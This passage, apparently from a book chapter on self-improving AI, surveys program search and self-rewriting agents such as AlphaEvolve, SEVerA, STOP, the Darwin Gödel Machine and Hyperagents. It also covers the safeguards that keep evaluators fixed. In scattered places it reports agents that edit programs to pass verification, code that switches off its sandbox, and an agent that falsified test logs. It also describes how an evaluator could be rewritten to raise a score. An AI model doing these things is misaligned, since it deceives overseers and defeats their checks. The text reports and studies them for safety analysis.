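The first practical difficulty is writing the axioms. To prove that a rewrite would improve an office assistant, someone would have to describe the shop, the colleagues and the payment system in formal logic, accurately enough for the conclusions to hold in reality. If the assistant contains a language model, the axioms would also have to describe a network with billions of learned weights, and nobody knows how to prove useful general statements about what such a network will produce.

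The target theorem then compares the reward the machine can expect over its remaining life if it makes the rewrite now with the reward if it keeps searching. Schmidhuber notes that the proof only needs to show which amount is larger, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a routine in the proof searcher is worth a moment's delay. Few improvements to today's agents are so simple. A test run could show that the coding agent described earlier fixed more bugs once the model received the end of each error report, but it is hard to see how anyone could have proved beforehand that this change would help, let alone that making it was better than continuing to search.

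Finding the proof could also take an impossibly long time. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the running time that shrinks as the technique gets longer. With ten possible instructions, a technique of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10²⁰. At a billion steps per second, the searcher would take over 3,000 years to give that technique the equivalent of a single step. Schmidhuber can still show that the searcher is optimal in the sense usual in theoretical computer science, which ignores constant factors, because this factor stays the same however hard the problem is. A Gödel machine could rewrite its searcher to be much faster, but it can't rewrite anything until it finds a first proof. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a practical machine should start with instead of having to prove them.

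The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives use benchmark scores instead of requiring proof. Another approach is to still require a proof, but of a much weaker claim.

### Proving one property

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, from the 1990s, describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The host computer has a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program.

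The host derives from the program's instructions a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the program on the way, the host will generally derive a different formula, which the old proof will not establish. The host therefore does not need to know who wrote the program or rely on a cryptographic signature. Checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can be hard. In early experiments with programs that filter network traffic, the check took between one and three milliseconds when the program was loaded, and the filters could then run at full speed without further safety checks.

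The proof does not have to show that the program is useful or better than the last version, so the method suits program search. The developers of the file server could adopt a policy that every deletion must immediately follow a successful permission check. The improver could then rewrite the server in any way, but every new version would need its own proof. A version without the check could not have one, so the host would reject it however well it scored. Löb's theorem causes no trouble, because the server does not have to prove that the host's checker is reliable. The policy carries over to every version because it belongs to the host. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes the same requirement for programs that modify themselves while running, so that it would remain possible to prove properties of the system as its code changes.

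The policy still has to cover everything that matters, including the routine that decides who has permission. If the improver can edit that routine, it can leave the permission check in place but make it always succeed.

### SEVerA

Agents pose a further difficulty, because the language model inside them may produce anything. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, deal with this by proving properties of the code around the model. In their system, a language model called the planner writes candidate agents in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a condition Φ that describes valid inputs and a condition Ψ that outputs must meet. The system keeps a candidate f only if the verifier can establish that:

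for every input x, if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(x, f(x)) holds

From the candidates that pass, the system picks the one with the highest score on its training tasks.

In one of the test tasks, the agent receives a Dafny program and a formal statement of what it should do, and has to add annotations that help the verifier confirm that the program does it. Agents sometimes cheat by editing the program to make it easier to verify, for example by changing a variable's starting value. The user's condition therefore requires the output to match the input program, apart from the annotations.

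SEVerA wraps every call to the model in code that enforces a contract, a condition that the output must meet. In this task, the wrapper prompts the model for an annotated program and compares the result with the original. If the model has changed the program itself, the wrapper rejects the result and prompts it again, stating which condition failed. After five failures, it uses a fallback, which is simple, ordinary code already proved to meet the contract. Here the fallback returns the original program unchanged, which rarely completes the task but cannot break the rule against editing.

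The contract holds whether the model or the fallback supplies the result, so the verifier can check the rest of the agent without assuming anything about the model. Retraining the model cannot break the guarantee, because a model that produced only nonsense would trigger the fallback every time. The planner writes the contracts for individual calls and may change them from one candidate to the next, but it cannot change the user's overall condition.

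Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with the underlying model on its own, with existing methods, and with a version of their search that did not enforce the user's condition. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the percentage of cases that broke the condition in brackets.

| Task | Model alone | Existing method | Search without the condition | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
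| Dafny annotation, HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) |
| Dafny annotation, DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) |
| Customer service, retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| Customer service, airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) |
| Turning word problems into formulas | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | not tested | 66.0 (0) |

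The zeros in the last column are expected, given the proofs. The higher completion rates are more surprising, since restricting a search might be expected to make it less successful. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the condition helps by ruling out shortcuts, which pushes the planner towards agents that do the task properly. On HumanEvalDafny, the search without the condition got 88.9% of programs past the verifier, but it had edited some of them. SEVerA still outperformed the existing methods when the researchers excluded every case in which the fallback supplied the answer.

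Some of the test sets were small, however. The airline test had 38 conversations, of which SEVerA completed 20 and the search without the condition completed 17, so a few different outcomes could have removed the gap. The existing method for customer service, a hand-built agent called Agent-C that checks each action while it runs, also had no violations. SEVerA improved on it by finding agents that completed more tasks under the same rules.

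The fallback supplied the result in 21.6% of airline cases and 15.6% of retail cases. Used alone, it completed about 5% of cases in each domain, so an agent that relies on it usually follows the policy by failing to help the customer. On HumanEvalDafny, removing feedback from rejected answers raised use of the fallback from 5.1% to 9.1% and lowered the completion rate from 97.0% to 88.8%.

The word problems tested whether the guarantee still holds after the model's weights change. Further training raised the completion rate from 53.2% to 66.0%, still with no violations. Another task was to recover a mathematical formula from noisy data, given known limits on its values. Formulas from PySR, a system based on genetic programming, broke those limits on the test data in 22 of 35 problems. SEVerA found verified formulas for 33 of the 35.

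As with the Gödel machine, all of this depends on the axioms. The user has to describe correctly how each tool behaves, and SEVerA does not verify these descriptions. It also relies on an accurate translation from Dafny into Python, which the agents run in. "No violations" means no violations of the user's condition, so if the airline omits one of its refund rules, an agent could break that rule in every conversation without any violation being recorded. The conditions also do not yet limit resources, such as how many times an agent may call a model.

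In the customer service tasks, the checker evaluates each proposed action using the history of earlier actions, so the guarantee depends on that history being accurate. A proof that the office assistant never spends more than £200 would mean little if the assistant could edit the record of its purchases. The proof would also still hold if the user withdrew permission on the 20th, so before each purchase the assistant would have to check that it still had permission, in a record it could not change.

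## How do language models search for better programs and agent designs?

SEVerA's planner stays the same throughout the search. In most program search with language models, a fixed improver likewise looks for a better version of something else, such as a scheduling rule, a mathematical construction or another agent.

Many of these systems descend from Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023). The user writes a scoring program and a first version of one function. FunSearch gives a language model a few earlier versions that scored well and prompts it to write a new one. It then runs and scores the new function, which may appear in a later prompt. The model's weights never change, so anything learned during the search has to be in those examples. Unlike GenProg, which could insert only statements already in the program, a language model can write new ones.

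*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduces Google DeepMind's successor to its earlier system, FunSearch, and compares the two. FunSearch edited 10 to 20 lines of Python, used millions of samples from the model, and had to evaluate each candidate within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language and usually needs only thousands of samples. It also benefits from larger models, while FunSearch did not.

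### AlphaEvolve's components

The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and puts special comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Everything else stays fixed, including the evaluator, which can return more than one score. The developers of the file server described earlier could mark the code that deletes files and leave the permission check outside the marks. AlphaEvolve then couldn't remove the check, even if no test covered it.

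At the start of each turn, the program database supplies a parent program and several others as inspiration. The prompt sampler combines them with their scores, the user's instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers. It can also add a language model's advice on how to improve the programs. AlphaEvolve keeps this advice in a separate database and evolves it too, so one part of the improver does change.

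In the original experiments, the prompts went to two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The model usually replies with a diff, a list of replacements, each containing the exact lines to remove and the new lines. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite all of it.

Testing one candidate program can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve gives a candidate harder tests only if it does well on easier ones. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. Even when the user cares about only one score, adding others often improves it. Novikov and colleagues suggest this is because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples to learn from.

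The database has to retain good programs without filling up with near-copies of the best one. AlphaEvolve combines two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. Island models keep several populations mostly separate, so that one early success does not take over all of them. Novikov and colleagues do not give the exact rule for keeping programs. In their outline, the loop adds every scored program to the database, while *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop that adds only correct programs with high scores. The difference matters for a change like the logging edit described earlier, which made a later repair possible but did not raise the score.

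Novikov and colleagues removed components one at a time to find out which mattered. In separate tests, they started every edit from the original program, left out the background material, left out the evolved advice, restricted the edits to one function, and used only a small model. Each change made the results clearly worse. They tested all five changes on only one problem, matrix multiplication, and two of them on a second.

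### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

The search edited a program that looks for lists of multiplications, rather than editing a list directly. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they give nearly the right products. The evaluator ran each version of the program from many random starts and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the results to whole or half numbers, so that a method that was only approximately right could not pass. The successful program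 resulted from 15 mutations. Some added random noise to help the program explore, and others added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values.

Saving one multiplication matters more for larger matrices, because the method can also be applied to their blocks. For 4096×4096 matrices, applying it at all six levels would take about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. In a footnote, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those methods cannot be applied to blocks in this way. The new method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying complex numbers takes more work. According to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, an independent paper has since given a method with 48 multiplications that needs only rational numbers.

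AlphaEvolve also improved the best known method for 13 other matrix sizes. On another set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, it lowered one bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve gave each new search program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and the best construction that earlier programs had found. A construction could therefore stay in use after the program that found it had been replaced. Early programs tended to be good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at small refinements, so a program that scored well late in the search might do badly if it had to start from nothing.

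### Scheduling and model training at Google

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory, it cannot take another job, and its remaining processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the machines that could take each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this rule:

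score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job would use half the free processor capacity and half the free memory on one machine. That machine scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine, the job would use half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule ranks the first machine higher, where the job would use equal shares of the free processor capacity and memory.

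Novikov and colleagues checked the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then Google introduced it across all its data centres. They report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found available and able to run the job. A bad rule could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that Borg had ruled out, even if the evaluator had scored the rule wrongly.

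AlphaEvolve also looked for a better rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications in a program used to train Gemini. The rule it found made the program run 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Here too the search was limited, since it could change how the program divided the work but not the calculation itself.

People had to do more checking when the search could edit the calculation. AlphaEvolve made one configuration of FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, 32% faster. The system compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers validated the change. Standard design tools independently found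 the same saving at a later stage.

### Results from 2026

Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its chips. The report credits AlphaEvolve with a 20% reduction in the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage. It also reports 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. On a problem in running electricity grids, AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found workable solutions from 14% to more than 88%.

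The mathematical results are much easier to check. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know one another or thirteen who are all strangers. Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report, says that AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on this number from 60 to 61. A network of 60 people that contains neither group is enough to prove the new bound, and a computer can check the network regardless of how it was found. AlphaEvolve raised four other lower bounds by one each: R(3,18) to 100, R(4,13) to 139, R(4,14) to 148 and R(4,15) to 159.

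Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects reports from early users. The payments company Klarna says it doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after trying nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reduced its forecasting error by over 5% in 200 iterations. Its evaluator combined short-term and long-term accuracy and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little demand, because Coolblue most wanted to avoid running out of stock.

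Google chose which customers to feature, and both Google and those customers have reasons to present the results favourably. Tech Jacks Solutions could not independently confirm the figures for Spanner or genetic variants. One university group says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s model of ageing with no prior knowledge of the literature. But Gemini's training data probably included that literature, so the result may partly reflect recall.

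### ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve

Google has kept AlphaEvolve's code closed, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems that followed it. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary coding agent, in 2025, and researchers have since used it in experiments on agents' permissions. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a Sakana AI system, open-source under the Apache 2.0 licence, that aims mainly to find good programs with fewer attempts.

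Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on fitting 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358. ShinkaEvolve beat that result with 150 candidate programs, and they say that earlier systems typically needed thousands.

Some of this efficiency comes from how ShinkaEvolve chooses parents. It gives each program a weight:

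weight = σ(λ(F − median F)) × 1/(1 + N)

F is the program's score, N is the number of children it already has, and λ controls how much the score matters. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose three programs score 26, 24 and 20, and have four, zero and one children, respectively. With λ = 0.5, their chances of becoming the next parent are about 21%, 71% and 8%. The second-best program is the most likely choice because the search has not yet tried to improve it.

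ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with existing ones before running it. If the new program is more than 95% similar to an existing one by a numerical measure, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This filter avoided many wasted evaluations, though nearly all the benefit came from the numerical measure. A third feature gives more work to whichever language models have recently produced the largest improvements. Lange and colleagues describe its advantage over using the models equally often as slight in one part of the paper and significant in another.

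The figure of 150 comes from one problem, and the earlier systems used different language models, so it doesn't show how much the search method alone contributed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by running OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a new system called CodeEvolve with matching settings and budgets. CodeEvolve outperformed both others on 6 of 9 problems and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9. CodeEvolve's own developers made the comparison. These totals don't establish whether OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve is better.

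In another experiment, ShinkaEvolve started with strong solutions to ten programming contests and improved their scores by about 2.3% on average. On one contest, the improvement would have moved the entry from fifth place to second. But most of the new programs stayed close to the starting solutions, even where the best human solutions suggested that much more improvement was possible. Lange and colleagues suspect the search had overfitted to its starting point. A program's basic approach can therefore last through many generations because the first version used it.

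### Searching for agents

The program that a search improves can also be an agent. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had a language model, called a meta-agent, write whole agents as code. Code can specify much more than a prompt can, such as how many times to call a model, which answers to compare and when to stop. The meta-agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, writes a new agent, tests it and adds it to the archive. Hu, Lu and Clune reported that the best agents it found outperformed hand-designed ones and kept this advantage with other models and subjects.

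Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve for a similar search, with 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each agent could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. After 75 generations, the best agent used seven calls. Three calls with different instructions each produced a solution, three more criticised and corrected those solutions, and the last combined them into one answer. If a step failed, the agent used a majority vote instead.

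The search scored every candidate on the same 30 questions, so the winner might have suited only those questions. Lange and colleagues therefore tested it on questions from other years. It still beat simpler agents, and its lead was larger on the 2025 questions than on the 2023 ones. They suggest that the model had already seen many of the 2023 questions in training, which left less room for improvement. The agent also improved the results of three models that were not used in the search.

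A control experiment for the Darwin Gödel Machine gives some idea of what a fixed meta-agent can achieve on programming tasks. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published figures. The original agent completed 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs and requests. The best agent completed 39% when a fixed meta-agent made the changes and 50% when the agents revised themselves.

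Systems from 2026 search more widely. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tests changes to the data, structure and training methods of AI models. People supply initial ideas and background knowledge, and a separate component turns each round's results into lessons for the next. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that ASI-Evolve's new design for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, gained 0.97 points on a benchmark, against 0.34 for a human design. These figures compare the quality of two designs. They do not support the article's description of ASI-Evolve as nearly three times faster at improving itself, because they do not measure speed or any change in its ability to find improvements.

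Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, go further than Hu, Lu and Clune by letting the system change how it makes improvements. Their system, HADA, searches for better optimisers, which are programs that find good solutions to numerical problems. A task agent edits the optimiser's code, and a hyper agent edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. Yu and colleagues report that, starting from a simple template, HADA produced optimisers that were better than the leading human-made ones on three kinds of problem.

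HADA's evaluator may not be fixed either. The agents edit a project that includes the code for testing the optimiser, and Yu and colleagues describe all the system's inputs as editable source files. Unless some further restriction protects the tests, an agent could raise its score by rewriting them. This would be a more direct form of reward hacking than H59's in EURISKO.

### What stays fixed

| System | What the search can change | What stays fixed |
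|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function | Model, evaluator, task |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked code, advice in prompts | Model, evaluator, task |
| ShinkaEvolve | Marked code, advice in prompts, how often it uses each model | Models, evaluator, task |
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | Whole agents | Meta-agent, evaluator, task |
| HADA | Optimiser code, both agents' instructions | Model |

Keeping the file server's permission check outside the marks prevents the model from editing it, but new code inside the marks could still delete files without going through the check. The marks only restrict which lines the model may edit, so restricting what those lines can do when they run requires another control.

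ShinkaEvolve rejects any edit that touches protected code, so a candidate cannot contain a rewritten evaluator. But the evaluator must run the candidate, and a running program may be able to interfere with other programs on the same machine. A version of PHP edited by GenProg falsified its test results this way, without changing the test script.

Google's AlphaEvolve cloud service runs the improver and the evaluator on different computers. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google runs the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler, while each customer's computers run the candidate programs and send back their scores. The database records each program's parents and ancestry, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Separating the search from the evaluation makes it harder for a candidate to tamper with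 the search, but the candidate still has whatever access the customer's testing program gives it on the customer's computers.

The task statement stays fixed during a run, but people often revise it between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting the scores to guide the search towards valid solutions. Some requirements become clear only when a candidate breaks them. At the software company JetBrains, engineers still control the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release, so they may catch violations that the evaluator missed.

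A search can also indirectly affect the language model that suggests its edits. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to suggest edits, sped up a program used to train Gemini, reducing the time needed to train future versions. Because the faster program does the same calculation, the speedup does not by itself make Gemini any better at suggesting edits, but the time saved could be used for more training.

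An evolved program can also change what a model learns. ShinkaEvolve searched for a better training rule for models made up of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each word. Without such a rule, a few experts may end up processing most of the words. Testing each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters, so Lange and colleagues ran only 30 iterations. They then tried the best rule on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, where it consistently did somewhat better than a standard rule. During the search, the score measured how well the model predicted text and how evenly it used its experts. A rule could also change the model in ways that didn't affect its score. If developers used such a rule to train the next model that ShinkaEvolve relies on, those changes would carry over into ShinkaEvolve itself.

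As a more direct route, Novikov and colleagues suggest training future Gemini models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. They expect this would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve as well. In 2025 they described the gains from AlphaEvolve's existing contributions to its own infrastructure and models as moderate, and said each feedback cycle took months.

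## How does an agent rewrite itself, and does it get better at it?

AlphaEvolve helps its successors only indirectly, by speeding up the training of later Gemini models. An improver can also work directly on its own code.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In 2023 Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Kalai described an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It starts from a short program called the seed improver, which takes a piece of code and a utility function that scores it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the seed improver is also code, it can work on itself if given a utility function that scores improvers.

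STOP calls this function the meta-utility. It runs an improver on a set of ordinary programming tasks and averages the scores of the solutions that come back. If each task consists of a utility function u and a starting solution s, the meta-utility of an improver I is:

û(I) = average over all tasks of u(I(u, s))

Each round then applies the current improver to itself:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(û, Iₜ)

Suppose the seed improver is tried on three tasks and its solutions score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so its meta-utility, the average score, is 0.5. It then uses the model to generate new versions of itself, one of which tests each solution and then requests a second round of edits. That version's solutions score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which raises the meta-utility to 0.6. STOP adopts this version and uses it to generate the next one.

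The average meta-utility rose over several rounds with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. Some of the improvers from the GPT-4 runs used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms. Zelikman and colleagues also took an improver developed on one kind of task and tried it on five others, where it found better solutions than the seed improver did. This is good evidence of a better improver, because the meta-utility measures the quality of what an improver produces. But the tasks were small. STOP also never changed the language model, so Zelikman and colleagues did not consider it full recursive self-improvement.

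"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation" measured how often the generated code switched off its sandbox, the restricted environment that limits what a program can do. GPT-4's code did so in 0.42% of cases, and in 0.46% when the prompt included a warning. At a rate of 0.42%, a search that makes a thousand edits would produce about four that switch off the sandbox.

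The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison presented in 2025, applies the same idea to a complete coding agent. It has no separate improver, so the best agent so far edits the agent's code to produce the next version. The agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Unlike STOP's meta-utility, this score measures how well the agent fixes bugs. The later agents may also have been better at editing agents, but we can't tell from the score alone.

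### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, starts with a simple coding agent that can run shell commands and has an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. In the main experiment, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model.

Each iteration begins by choosing parents from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

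weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. ShinkaEvolve's formula has almost the same form. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One that solved 50% of its tasks and has four working children has about a 25% chance of selection, one that solved 40% and has none has about a 69% chance, and one that solved 20% and has one has about a 6% chance. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being selected. Because n counts only working children, an agent's weight stays the same even after it produces ten broken children in a row.

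A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. It reads the parent's code, its log from one failed task, the patch it submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. It must use these to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written like a request from a user of the software. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code, without seeing the failed task.

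The child first tries ten tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140. The system adds any child that can still edit a codebase to the archive, whatever its score. This rule would keep a change like the logging edit described earlier. The best agent's lineage includes two versions that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56.

After 80 iterations, the agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in the SWE-bench subset, up from 20.0%. The leading human-designed open-source agent that SWE-bench's maintainers had checked solved 51.0% of the same subset. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. It rose less on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, which suggests that selection had partly fitted the agent to the search tasks.

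Most of the changes were to tools and workflow. The agent gained an editor that could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. It also began to check its own patches, and if one was empty or changed only test files, the agent discarded it and tried again, up to three attempts in all. A human developer might well have made any of these changes.

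The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing probably accounted for most of the bill.

Two control experiments removed parts of the system. In one, the initial agent made all the edits, and the best score was 39%. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reports from the public logs that this run never scored above 23.3%.

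The agent could rewrite its own Python code, including its prompts and tools. It could not change its language model, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the instructions given to o1. It ran in a sandbox with a time limit. Its developers found no harmful behaviour in the main experiments, although an agent in a separate experiment falsified its test logs. They suggest that a later system could include a part that cannot be modified and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

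### High scores and fertile descendants

The selection formula favours agents that score well and have few children, but it doesn't include how well those children did. An agent may score well because of many special cases that make its code hard to edit, while a cleaner agent with a lower score may have much better descendants.

Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues tried to select directly for good descendants. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) is named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, whose term "clade" means an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity measures how good the agents in its clade can be expected to become. They show that, under certain assumptions, a system with the exact value of this quantity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine.

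No one can know it exactly, because most of the descendants do not exist yet. The system estimates it from the ones that do:

estimate = S/(S + F)

S is the number of test tasks that the agent and all its descendants have passed, and F is the number they have failed. Suppose each agent is tested on 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 20 and 19, so the estimate for A is 69/180, or 38%. Agent B passes only 25, but its two children pass 33 and 35, so its estimate is 93/180, or 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give A the larger weight, because A has the higher score and both agents have two children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. Its choice is partly random, so that clades with few results are still sometimes chosen. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it doesn't have to run a full batch of tests on an agent that is clearly poor.

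On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent from this search solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The gaps between successive scores are only two tasks each. The difference in computing was clearer against the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used 1,231 processor hours to this search's 517, than against the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which used 572.

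An agent's descendants may do well because it writes good edits or because they inherited good code from it, and the estimate also doesn't separate these two causes. In He's analysis of the main Darwin Gödel Machine run, when two parents differed in score, most of the difference carried over to their children. A clade can therefore have a high pass rate even if no agent in it has become better at writing edits.

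### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent good at the test tasks is also good at editing agents. This is reasonable when the tasks involve programming, but an agent that got better at reviewing scientific papers would probably be no better at rewriting its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by putting a task agent and an improver, called the meta agent, into one editable program. The improver may rewrite the task agent, itself or both, and it gets no instructions from a separate model about what to work on. It starts with little more than a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, plus access to earlier results and the number of iterations left. The rest of the system resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, including an archive that keeps any child that still runs.

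In one experiment, the system worked on two kinds of task at once. The agent read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them, and it wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The reward functions had to make the robot walk during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks the search had not used.

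| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Figures in one agent's stored notes imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers it was working on, so an agent that always answered "reject" in the right format would have scored about 50%. Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either task. The result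 is still respectable, because Hyperagents did not need the new instructions that people had to write to adapt the Darwin Gödel Machine.

On Polyglot, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. Making the improver editable therefore gave no advantage in programming, where that system's assumption holds.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the improvers themselves on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. These programs had developed on paper review and robot rewards. Each had 50 iterations to produce a better grader but could not change itself, so any difference between the improvers had to come from how they were when the test began. The measure, called improvement@50, is the best new agent's test score minus the starting agent's.

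| Brought from the earlier tasks | Improvement@50 (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence so far of an agent system that improved its own improver. It comes close to meeting Sunehag's definition of recursive gain, since the later improver produced a bigger improvement in the same number of iterations. The improvers had begun to record scores across versions to see which changes had helped, and to keep notes for their successors. In one note, an improver wrote that version 65 had over-corrected the paper reviewer, which was now accepting 94% of papers. The next note contained a plan for a stricter set of rules.

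But the starting improver was a very weak baseline. In 50 iterations, it usually failed to fix even the format of the grader's answers. A grader that always gave the most common of the four possible grades, in the right format, would have been right at least a quarter of the time. Competent instructions written by a person would have been a stronger baseline.

The advantage also shrank over time. In a longer experiment, the improvers could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations. Programs brought from the earlier tasks reached 0.640, and programs that started from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have provided a head start. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

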